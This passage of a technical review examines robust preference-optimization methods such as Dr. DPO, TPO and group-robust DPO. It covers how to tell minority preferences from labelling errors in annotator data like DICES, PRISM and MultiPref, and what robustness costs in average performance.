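A likely explanation is that a few reversed labels on obvious pairs clearly conflict with what the policy has learned from the other pairs, so Dr. DPO can discount them. At a 40% rate, the attacker has reversed all the clearest comparisons. The policy may then learn the reversed pattern, and Dr. DPO would discount the correct labels that contradict it. TPO's penalty limits how confident the policy can become in any label, right or wrong, so TPO depends less on the policy having learned the right pattern first.

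Jian and Yang chose each method's settings using clean validation labels. A developer facing a real attack might not have clean labels, and would then have to choose β', γ or ρ using data that the attacker may also have altered.

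## Telling a minority preference from a labelling error

Methods that give less weight to badly fitting pairs treat dissenting labels as probable mistakes, while worst-case methods treat them as a sign that the policy serves someone badly. The right treatment depends on facts about the annotators that anonymous comparisons do not contain.

### Why the labels alone cannot settle it

Let p be the share of people who really prefer B, and let ε be the probability that a random error reverses a label. The share of labels favouring B is then

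q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

A 20% share of labels favouring B can come from p = 0.2 with no errors, from p = 0.125 with ε = 0.1, or from p = 0 with ε = 0.2. If each comparison has one label from an anonymous annotator, the labels are independent draws that favour B with probability 0.2 in all three cases, so any given data set has the same probability under each explanation. A procedure that uses only these data therefore cannot distinguish the three cases, whatever its loss function, and more labels of the same kind only improve the estimate of q.

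Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a more general version of this result. They allow for a further explanation, which is that some annotators have no preference and guess because the form offers only A or B. They describe each pair of responses with three numbers:

- μ is the share of labels for A minus the share for B.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between people in their average answer, counting A as +1 and B as −1.
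- α is the share of answers that would have been a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the form had allowed it.

Anonymous labels determine μ but are compatible with any α and τ that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

In the 80/20 example μ is 0.6, so α can range from 0 to 0.4 and τ from 0 to 0.64. The split could arise because a fifth of the annotators always prefer B (τ = 0.64), or because two in five answers are guesses and nobody prefers B (α = 0.4). Saravanan and colleagues also show that any test based on anonymous labels fails at least half the time in one of two such cases.

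Methods that detect labelling errors without information about annotators must rely on an assumption instead. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a model matching the clean data gives flipped labels almost no probability. This assumption fails when 80% of people really prefer A and 20% prefer B, because a label flipped from A to B is then one that a fifth of them would have given anyway. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which adapts DPO to image generation, favours the majority preference and aims to "mitigate the negative impact of minority samples".

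### One example, read twice

The table lists the margin each method reaches in the 80/20 example. The third column gives the loss for the 20% if they are people who prefer B. The last column gives the loss on correct labels if everyone prefers A.

| Method and setting | Margin for A | Dissenters' loss, if the 20% are people | Everyone's loss, if the 20% are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-robust DPO, shared prompt | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
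| KL limit, radius 0.223 or more | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| KL limit, radius 0.028 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case flips, rate 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.33 |
| cDPO, rate 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Average DPO | 1.39 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| rDPO, rate 0.1 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 0.13 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 2 | 2.77 | 2.83 | 0.06 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 1 (default) | no limit | no limit | towards 0 |

If the 20% are people with a minority preference, the methods at the top of the table protect them best, and Dr. DPO at its default setting protects them least. If the 20% are labelling errors, the ranking reverses exactly, because a larger margin always raises the loss in the third column and lowers the loss in the fourth.

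Group-robust DPO uses group labels, which the other methods lack. Random errors would affect every group equally, so all groups would have the same loss and the method would settle at 1.39, not zero. Its entry in the last column applies only if all the errors come from one group, such as a team of annotators who misread the rating scale.

Errors and dissent can also occur together. Correcting errors conflicts with protecting a minority only because the error rate is unknown. A developer who knew the rate could correct for it, as rDPO does, and then decide how much weight to give the real dissenters.

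### The same problem in earlier machine learning

Researchers faced this problem in supervised learning before preference optimization. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognition, where people who get poor results stop using the product. The minority then supplies less data for the next round of training, and a model trained to minimize average loss serves it even worse. They instead minimized the worst-case loss over distributions near that of the data, which limits the loss of any sufficiently large group without recording who belongs to it. In a text autocomplete task, this made minority users more satisfied.

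*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that DRO performed poorly and unstably on large real data sets, and identified its sensitivity to outliers as one cause. The paper's method sets aside a chosen fraction of the data, taking the examples with the highest loss, and applies the worst-case objective to the rest.

In the 80/20 example, setting aside the highest-loss tenth of the labels removes half of those for B. With a KL radius of 0.223, the margin is then 0.55 instead of zero. Setting aside the highest-loss fifth removes every label for B, and the margin grows without limit. The developer therefore has to supply the share of errors, which cannot be estimated from anonymous labels. DORO is more likely to work when outliers have much higher losses than the minority's examples, but here an honest label for B and a mistaken one have the same loss.

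### Asking the same person twice

Repeated labels from the same annotator make it possible to tell a minority preference from a labelling error. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. The table applies this result to four explanations of the same 80/20 split.

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Difference |
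|---|---|---|---|
| 20% always prefer B | 32% | 0% | 32 points |
| 12.5% prefer B, and a tenth of labels are wrong | 32% | 18% | 14 points |
| 40% have no preference and guess | 32% | 20% | 12 points |
| Everyone prefers A, and a fifth of labels are wrong | 32% | 32% | 0 points |

Repeats clearly separate committed dissent from random error, but they barely separate the cases in the two middle rows, which call for different responses. Letting annotators answer "no preference" would distinguish those two cases because it measures α directly.

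Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated pairs that each required removing noise, personalizing the model, or asking people for more information. With only the 512 anonymous labels on each pair, the choice of action was close to chance. Adding repeat labels identified the pairs that needed personalizing, and adding an abstention option identified those that needed more information. Reliably identifying all three kinds of pair required both additions. The simulated annotators follow the theory's assumptions exactly, so the test confirms the calculations but provides little evidence about real people.

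Developers don't collect 512 labels for every pair in a training set. But the formula also holds on average over many pairs, so a developer could estimate the typical level of persistent disagreement from a few labels on each of several thousand pairs. This would show how much of the disagreement in a data set is persistent, but not which individual labels are wrong.

The method assumes that a person's two answers are linked only by their underlying preference. Someone who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it to appear consistent, which makes an error look like a preference. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will also answer consistently if the order stays the same. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) deals with this habit by fitting a personal preference and a position bias separately for each annotator. Reversing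 the order on the second showing would also reveal it.

### Annotator identities and patterns across prompts

Exact repeats are rare, but many annotators label a large number of pairs. Suppose each one labels ten pairs that raise the same issue, such as whether a short answer is better than a thorough one. If a fifth of the annotators consistently hold the minority preference, 80% make the majority choice all ten times and 20% make the opposite choice all ten times. If instead each label has a 20% chance of being a random error, only 11% of annotators make the majority choice every time, and about one in ten million makes the opposite choice every time. Methods that cluster annotators rely on this difference. They are less useful for someone who dissents on a single topic, because a single sincere dissent looks the same as a mistake.

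Even two labels per person help if they are known to come from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* trains a model to predict both labels jointly, and they can concern different prompts. It uses this model to estimate how much the difference in reward between two responses varies from person to person, which standard estimators cannot estimate from anonymous labels. It uses the estimate to correct DPO towards the average reward.

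Knowing who gave each label does not help if the method assumes only one answer can be right. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability together with a single true preference for each pair. In the 80/20 example, an annotator who always sides with the minority would look less reliable than one who answers at random, because they never match the majority.

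*RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability score for each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref. Using the scores raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 39.3% to 44.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 26.4% to 28.8%. Most annotators had high scores, but a sizeable number had low scores, so their labels counted for less in training. Both careless annotators and those who consistently disagree with the majority would score low, and the higher win rates don't show which group lost influence.

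A single reliability score is also a crude summary of an annotator, because someone who judges medical answers carefully may hurry through poems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the usual reliability parameter stays fixed across all contexts.

### Declared groups, and groups with noisier labels

People can also state which group they belong to or what they believe. This requires a survey that participants are willing to answer, and it helps only if the survey covers the source of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues attach a stated belief to each preference, which lets them track common and rare views separately during training. Under DPO, the margins for the most common belief rose, while those for the least common belief stayed negative and fell further.

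Knowing which group a label came from is not enough to tell whether it is accurate. Suppose everyone in a small group prefers B, but 30% of the group's labels are wrong because its members are working in a second language. The labels split 70/30, as they would if they were accurate and the group was divided. The group's loss cannot fall below 0.61, so group-robust DPO might keep giving it extra weight indefinitely. Weighting by reliability would instead reduce the group's influence, even though its members all agree.

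Repeated labels can also resolve this. Members of the noisy group would contradict themselves 42% of the time, while members of the divided group never would. Solving 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.42 gives an error rate of 0.3, and correcting for it recovers the unanimous preference for B. The correction works only if the errors are independent, because someone who misreads the same idiom twice gives the same wrong answer twice.

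### DICES: the same conversations, rated by everyone

DICES is a data set of safety ratings built to study disagreement. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. They recruited evenly across age and ethnic groups and removed 19 raters for poor work. On average, the remaining 104 rated just over 60% of the conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about 6%.

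Trust and safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. A stricter standard among the experts would produce this lopsided pattern, which purely random errors usually would not.

The 22 Latine raters also agreed with one another significantly more than members of other groups did on one measure of agreement, and the 25 White raters did on two others. But members of such a group may agree just as much with outsiders. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. A value of 1 means membership makes no difference, and a higher value means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To check whether a high value could be due to chance, the method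 repeatedly shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters and counts how often the shuffled groups produce a value as extreme. The paper applies this method to DICES and to social media posts rated for offensiveness, and finds systematic disagreement along demographic lines.

The choice of groups also matters. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which safety ratings differed little by ethnicity or gender alone but differed between combinations of the two. A developer who recorded only gender would have found little disagreement between groups to preserve.

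Removing the 19 poor raters also changed who was represented, because they included 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. These are reasonable signs of carelessness, but a person who sincerely considered all 350 conversations safe would also fail the second check. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work. Each person rated each conversation once, so the data contain no exact repeats.

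### PRISM: many people, few shared questions

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a far wider population, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. It contains their survey answers about their backgrounds and values, and their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics and scored up to four models' answers to their opening message.

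The models' ranking depended on who scored them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, another gained seven in Africa, and a third fell four in the United States. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Some may be due to differences in what people asked about, because rankings also changed with the topic.

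Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. In the US sample, a panel of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of the same size, but its choices were worse for people who were not white. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three randomly chosen others.

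These results show that preferences vary between people, but cannot show how much of the disagreement on a given answer is error. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM assigns each conversation to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. Kirk and colleagues did find some cases where different people asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, and their preferences still differed.

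### MultiPref: four labels for each pair

MultiPref has two labels from crowdworkers and two from experts for each of its 10,461 comparisons. Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of these, the experts preferred one response and the crowdworkers preferred the other.

Random errors alone could produce this result, even though it looks like strong evidence of a systematic difference between experts and crowdworkers. Leaving ties aside, if all four annotators had the same preference and each label had an 18% chance of being wrong, the two groups would still make opposite unanimous choices in about 9% of such comparisons.

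A better test is to look at which annotators chose which response. When four annotators split evenly between A and B, there are six possible arrangements, and in two of them both experts choose one response and both crowdworkers choose the other. If the type of annotator made no difference, a third of all evenly split comparisons would divide this way. A much higher share would be evidence that the two types differ.

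Another way to estimate how many disagreements are mistakes is to read them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) developed a list of causes by examining 100 examples each from MultiPref and a second data set, HelpSteer2. The causes include differing preferences about length and format, personal taste, and whether a model should have refused. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), this work found disagreement in over 30% of examples in both data sets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. If that is right, treating every dissenting label as a mistake would be wrong most of the time. But the researchers judged the causes from the text, and a plausible reason to disagree may not be the reason the annotator had.

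*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines error more broadly. It removes logically inconsistent labels as errors and keeps disagreement, which it defines as variation that leaves "the core preference relationship" intact. Under that definition, differing over how much better A is than B counts as disagreement, but preferring B does not.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

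Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured how often raters contradicted themselves in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. They counted a contradiction when the same person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

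In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had formed one on the spot. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view. The sample contains only contradictions, so these proportions do not apply to the data set as a whole. Some scores may also have changed simply because PRISM shows several answers together, and a person may reasonably score the same answer lower when it appears beside a better one.

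PluriHarms comes closer to measuring how often labels are flipped. For four pairs of prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues decided in advance which prompt was more harmful. People scored the milder one more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 cases, or 7.9%. For three other pairs with the same meaning but different wording, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Both figures depend heavily on whether the researchers judged the meanings correctly, because there were only seven pairs in total.

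The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and harm ratings, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, a filter meant to remove noise would also remove people with moderate views. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not predict from a person's background whose labels the filter would remove.

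Consistency checks also miss annotators who reliably apply a different standard. Two annotators may read "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Both would answer repeated questions consistently, so their disagreement would look like a stable difference in preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend revising the question in such cases and suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood it.

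## What robustness costs in average performance

Training for the worst-off group usually takes something from everyone else. A simple way to express the cost is the average performance lost for each point the worst group gains, with both changes measured on the same test data:

price = (DPO's average − robust method's average) / (robust method's worst group − DPO's worst group).

If average accuracy falls by 2 points and worst-group accuracy rises by 6, the average drops 0.33 points for each point the worst group gains. For losses, the equivalent ratio is the rise in average loss divided by the fall in worst-group loss. In the 80/20 example with a shared prompt, group-robust DPO raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.69 and lowers the minority's from 1.61 to 0.69, a ratio of 0.21.

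Some experiments report that robust training improved both the average and the worst group. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, raised both groups' win rates above those of a policy trained on one pooled reward. With unlimited data, full training and no shift between training and test data, no method could improve on DPO's average loss, because DPO minimizes that loss directly. A better average than DPO's on unshifted data therefore suggests that DPO overfitted, had not finished training, or used poor settings. The average can also improve because the test measures something other than the loss.

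### Loss, accuracy, win rates and benchmarks

How much average performance a robust method gives up depends on what the developer measures. Suppose the method moves the margin in the 80/20 example from 1.39 to 0.85. The minority's loss falls by a quarter, from 1.61 to 1.20, while the average loss rises by only 0.03. Accuracy does not change, because the margin still favours A. The generated text barely changes either. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the odds of producing A fall from about a million to one to about 4,800 to one, so a user from the minority would not notice the improvement.

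Win rates measure the responses a policy writes, but they depend on the judge. When Kim and colleagues trained without added noise, the mildest version of DPO-PRO earned a higher reward than DPO but a slightly lower win rate. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a sharper disagreement between measures when they compared ordinary fine-tuning on good answers with DPO, Dr. DPO and group-robust DPO on questions about European financial regulation. Fine-tuning received the highest score from a panel of three language models but the lowest on a rule-based check of citations against the official answers. Its answers contained three times as many citations, most of them unsupported. DPO and group-robust DPO wrote shorter answers and did best on the citation check among the trained models. Compared with fine-tuning, both appeared to lower average performance when judged by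 the panel and to raise it when measured by the citation check.

General benchmarks separately measure whether training damaged the model's other abilities. Jian and Yang trained LLaMA-3.2-1B with four methods and scored each version on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Dr. DPO had the highest average, at 28.95, followed by TPO at 28.77, DPO at 28.30 and WDPO at 28.00. But Dr. DPO came last on their preference benchmark with the same base model.

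### TPO: three kinds of robustness in one objective

TPO combines three protections that other methods offer separately. Its adversary can change the mix of groups, alter the prompts slightly, and flip some of the labels. For one comparison from group g, the loss is

max over δ of [log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ_g × max(m, 0) − (γ/2) ‖δ‖²].

Here δ is a small change to the prompt's embeddings, m is the margin computed with the changed prompt, and γ sets how heavily the objective penalizes large changes. The middle term is the penalty for worst-case label flips. TPO averages this loss within each group, then minimizes the largest weighted sum of these averages. The weights must stay within a fixed total variation distance of the groups' shares in the training data, whereas group-robust DPO does not limit them this way.

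Each training step has three parts:

1. Change each prompt's embeddings in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Update the group weights as group-robust DPO does, then bring them back within the permitted distance.
3. Update the policy on the weighted loss.

Jian and Yang also test each protection on its own. The group-only version, which is group-robust DPO with a limit on the weights, added about 3.5 minutes to a training run on two H100 processors. The full method added about 15 minutes, mostly because it changes the prompts.

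### The emotion benchmark

For each short social-media text in the benchmark, a base model generates eight completions of the first few words. The completions that score highest and lowest on a reward mixing fear (80%) with anger (20%) form a comparison. Jian and Yang sorted these comparisons into six clusters by the similarity of their text embeddings. The clusters make up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data, but equal shares of the test data under group shift.

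The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Average, no shift | Worst group, no shift | Average, group shift | Worst group, group shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 81.80 | 76.15 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 81.36 | 81.65 | 77.06 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 82.72 | 78.90 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.96 | 76.76 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 82.84 | 80.43 |
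| TPO, labels only | 85.64 | 78.28 | 82.77 | 77.98 |
| TPO, all three | 86.95 | 85.12 | 84.61 | 81.65 |

Without shift, WDPO lowered average accuracy by 2.00 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 6.35, a loss of 0.31 average points for each point gained in the worst group. The prompts-only version lowered the average by 0.94 points and raised the worst group by 5.99. Group weighting, the only component designed to improve the worst group, lowered the average by 1.97 points without improving the worst group. Full TPO improved the worst group by more than 7 points without lowering the average.

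Under group shift, every method except Dr. DPO improved average performance. This is partly because the average now counts the smallest cluster as much as the largest, so some of the same improvements raise both the average and worst-group accuracy. A developer quoting an average therefore needs to say whether it weights groups by their share of the training data, by their expected share of users, or equally.

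The results for LLaMA-3.2-1B look quite different.

| Method | Average, no shift | Worst group, no shift | Average, group shift | Worst group, group shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.75 | 86.19 | 88.23 | 83.44 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.16 | 81.00 | 84.65 | 79.87 |
| WDPO | 87.53 | 84.17 | 87.24 | 80.86 |
| TPO, groups only | 89.03 | 87.02 | 88.61 | 83.39 |
| TPO, all three | 90.57 | 87.55 | 89.11 | 83.50 |

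WDPO scored worse than DPO on all four measures, so it lost average performance without gaining robustness. Full TPO scored best on every measure, but its lead over DPO for the worst group under group shift was only 0.06 points. Group weighting changed both group-shift measures by less than half a point.

### How far to trust these figures

The differences between seeds are large compared with many of the gains. For Qwen under group shift, group weighting raised worst-group accuracy by 0.61 points, while the standard deviation across seeds was 0.92 for DPO and 1.40 for group weighting. TPO beat DPO on the same model by 5.50 points, much more than either standard deviation.

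The seeds do not cover a second source of error. Changing the mix of groups changes the average but not the accuracy within any group, so worst-group accuracy should be the same with and without group shift. For WDPO on Qwen, it was 84.13% without shift and 78.90% with it. The averages also conflict, because groups that all score at least 84.13% cannot average 82.72% in any mixture. Full TPO and the prompts-only version have the same inconsistency.

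The likely cause is that the two test sets contain different comparisons, with very few from the smallest clusters when there is no shift. Worst-group accuracy can evidently change by 5 points depending on which comparisons are in the test set. WDPO's figure of 0.31 depends on a worst-group gain of 6.35 points on one test set, but the gain was 2.75 points on the other.

The choice of settings also affects how much average performance is lost. Jian and Yang selected each method's radii by average accuracy on unshifted validation data, which favours settings that lose little average accuracy, even if a larger radius would have helped the worst group more. This makes the result for group weighting on Qwen puzzling. One of the radii they tried was 0.01, at which the weights can hardly move and the objective is almost the same as DPO's. Selecting by average accuracy should therefore have kept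 group weighting close to DPO's average, but it ended up 2 points lower. Part of that loss may come from drawing a separate batch from each group, as the implementation does, rather than from the worst-case objective.

More fundamentally, the benchmark's six groups are clusters of similar text, and one reward function labels every comparison, so a policy could in principle serve all six perfectly. A loss in average performance is unavoidable when two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, and this benchmark does not include that case.

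Even Jian and Yang's test of changed preferences is mild. They reversed the reward to 80% anger and 20% fear, but DPO's average accuracy fell by only 4 points on Qwen and 2 on LLaMA. The two rewards must agree on most of the test pairs, because otherwise a policy trained mainly to prefer fearful text would do worse on the new labels.

### Paying for part of the protection

Ramesh and colleagues warn that their worst-case objective may be too conservative, and propose a mixture of the two objectives:

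(1 − χ) × Σ μ_g L_g + χ × max over g of L_g.

L_g is group g's average loss, and the developer chooses the weights μ_g and the trade-off parameter χ. At χ = 0 the objective is an ordinary weighted average, and at χ = 1 it is group-robust DPO. The algorithm changes only slightly. Each group's weight becomes (1 − χ)μ_g + χα_g, and the adversary controls only α_g.

In the 80/20 example, let μ be the groups' actual shares. As long as the minority is worse off, its effective weight is 0.2 + 0.8χ. The last column shows the average performance lost in moving to each row from the one above.

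| χ | Margin for A | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Price of this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | – |
| 0.125 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 0.375 or more | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

DPO stops at a minimum of the average loss, where the curve is flat. A small move away from that minimum therefore barely raises the average, while the minority's loss starts falling at once. Each further step raises the average by more. A developer who cares about both measures has good reason to choose a small positive χ, but much less reason to optimize fully for the worst case.

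The choice of μ matters as much as the choice of χ. Ramesh and colleagues mention giving every group the same weight, and they leave the tuning of χ to future work. In this example, equal weights already put the margin at zero, so χ has no effect and average performance drops by the full amount even at χ = 0.

A smaller radius works in much the same way. With two groups, χ = 0.125 gives the same policy as a total variation radius of 0.1, since both raise the minority's weight to 30%. With more groups they differ, because χ takes weight from every group in proportion to μ, whereas the total variation adversary takes it from the lowest-loss groups first. Jian and Yang found that varying the group radius had little effect on LLaMA-3.2-1B. The label radius mattered more, with moderate values improving accuracy and large ones reducing it.

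### Regularization and early stopping

A model flexible enough to fit every training example can bring the loss of every group close to zero. A worst-case objective then has nearly the same solution as an average one, even if the model still does much worse on new examples from some groups. Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that this happens with large image and text classifiers. Group DRO did little for the worst group on new data unless they regularized far more strongly than usual or stopped training early. According to Rakhmasari and colleagues, group DRO with either change improves worst-group accuracy considerably and lowers average accuracy slightly.

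The same problem could arise in preference training, because a large policy can fit nearly every pair that has a single label. DPO regularizes somewhat through β, and TPO's label penalty adds more regularization. But Jian and Yang used β = 0.1 for every method, so their results do not show whether group weighting would do better with stronger regularization.

Xu and colleagues provide a little evidence on early stopping. They trained LLaMA-3.2-1B with ordinary DPO for two, four and six epochs. Between the second and sixth epochs, scores fell by about 2 points in varied reasoning, mathematics and multistep reasoning. Instruction following was 48% at all three stopping points. Overfitting therefore lowered some scores modestly in this experiment, but it cannot explain why KLDPO reached 56% in instruction following. Xu and colleagues did not measure worst-group performance.

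Early stopping is also a useful baseline for any robust method. In the 80/20 example, ordinary DPO starts at a margin of zero and climbs to 1.39, passing through every policy in the table above. Stopping it at 0.85 gives the same result as a worst-case objective with χ = 0.125, without an adversary or group labels. Real data have many prompts, and a robust objective can shift weight between them in ways that early stopping cannot. Demonstrating that advantage, however, requires a comparison with a DPO policy whose stopping point and β are well chosen.

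### Gains over a weak baseline

The first two columns come from Xu and colleagues, who used prompts from HelpSteer2, and the last two come from Jian and Yang, who used UltraFeedback. Both groups trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with DPO and scored it on the same leaderboard. All figures are percentages, and the robust methods use τ = 0.01 and a label radius of 0.005.

| Benchmark | DPO, HelpSteer2 | KLDPO, HelpSteer2 | DPO, UltraFeedback | TPO, UltraFeedback |
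|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |

KLDPO scored 13 points higher than its own DPO baseline in instruction following and 19 points higher in mathematics. But its scores are within 3 points of Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO on all six benchmarks, so much of the apparent gain could come from comparing KLDPO with a DPO run that had gone badly.

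The experiments differ in several ways that could account for this. Jian and Yang trained for one epoch with β at 0.1. Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.01, which lets the policy move much further from the reference policy and so makes it easier to damage abilities such as mathematics. A larger β might have prevented the damage as well as KLDPO did, but the prompts also differ, so the table is not enough to confirm this. The 3B model is partly an exception, because KLDPO scored 74% in instruction following, far above DPO's scores in the two papers (55% and 61.5%).

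Xu and colleagues found that WDPO raised instruction following on the 1B model from 48% to between 49% and 52%, but in Jian and Yang's experiment it lowered the score from 51.3% to 47.9%.

TPO's own gains are smaller and start from a stronger baseline. At a label radius of 0.005, the average over the six benchmarks rose from 41.8 to 43.0 on the 8B model, and instruction following accounts for more than half of the increase. These figures give no sign that TPO damages general abilities, but they don't measure performance on the worst-off groups, even though Jian and Yang used UltraFeedback's categories as groups during training.

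### Larger models and groups of people

Jian and Yang also ran the emotion benchmark on two 3B models. The table averages results across shifts in groups, prompts, preferences, and all three together.

| Model | DPO average | TPO average | DPO worst group | TPO worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 82.6 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.1 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 87.6 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
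| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 84.0 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 86.3 |

TPO improved both measures on every model, so average performance rose along with robustness. Within each model family, DPO did worse on the larger model, and TPO's average gain was greater there. Jian and Yang suggest that a lower baseline leaves more room for improvement. The DPO settings may also have suited the larger models poorly, in which case better tuning would shrink the gain. If each model generated its own completions, the pairs may also have differed in difficulty.

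Evidence from human comparisons on larger models is often not broken down by group. Sahu and Wells found that KLDPO reduced the share of human comparisons with a negative margin from 23.7% to 21.9% on an 8B model. This again suggests that robustness does not lower average performance, but they did not divide the annotators into groups.

Two papers from 2026 report results for groups of real people, though neither trains a policy on a worst-group objective. *MixDPO* (2026) replaces DPO's single preference strength with a distribution of strengths. On PRISM, its average margin was at least as high as DPO's for every demographic group examined. But a policy can increase its margins without ordering more comparisons correctly, so accuracy for each group would be a better test of whether any group did worse.

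*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses human votes to choose among finished models. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for picking a model, chosen so that no rival model is expected to win more than half of its votes against the pick. The robust version lets an adversary change the mix of voter groups, up to a limit called the radius. Preferences varied widely between groups. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular than Opus 4 Thinking with groups voting in languages other than English, although Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall. A larger radius raised the worst group's win rate on held-out votes, modestly lowered the best-off groups' rates, and spread the probability over more models. On votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, the gap between training and test win rates shrank from about 6% to 2%.

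Theory predicts this pattern when people really disagree, with some groups losing so that others can gain. The losses may be smaller than under a single policy, because a lottery can give each group its preferred model some of the time.

### What a fair test should report

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure because it is the lowest of several estimates, each based on only part of the test data. Suppose a policy has a true accuracy of 80% on each of six groups, and the test set has 100 comparisons from each group. The lowest of the six measured accuracies will average about 75%. Reducing the standard error for one group to 1 point takes 1,600 comparisons. If that group makes up 3% of an ordinary test set, the whole set would need more than 53,000 comparisons.

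Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined these problems in prompt optimization, which searches for better instructions while leaving the model unchanged. Their statistical points apply equally to training:

- **Chance gains.** On a set of online comments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. If none of the prompts had been any better than the original, the best of 36 would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average.
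- **A change of worst group.** One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, and the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points.
- **The number of groups.** On another data set, 17 prompts gave significant gains in overall accuracy. When Marchenko and Somov split the same examples into ten random groups, none of the worst-group gains was significant.
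- **Dependence on the model.** Four prompts significantly improved the initially worst group on one model. None of these gains held on either of two other models, and some became significant losses.

A paper on preference training should give the accuracy and the number of test comparisons for every group, along with the average and minimum accuracy. Readers can then calculate the average for whatever mix of users they expect, and see whether accuracy rose for the group that did worst under DPO. Repeating the analysis with random groups of the same sizes would show how low the minimum falls by chance.

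Training with several seeds is necessary but not sufficient for estimating the uncertainty in average performance, because the runs usually share one test set. Resampling the test comparisons estimates the uncertainty that comes from the test set. If several comparisons come from the same person, they should be resampled together, since one person's choices tend to be alike.

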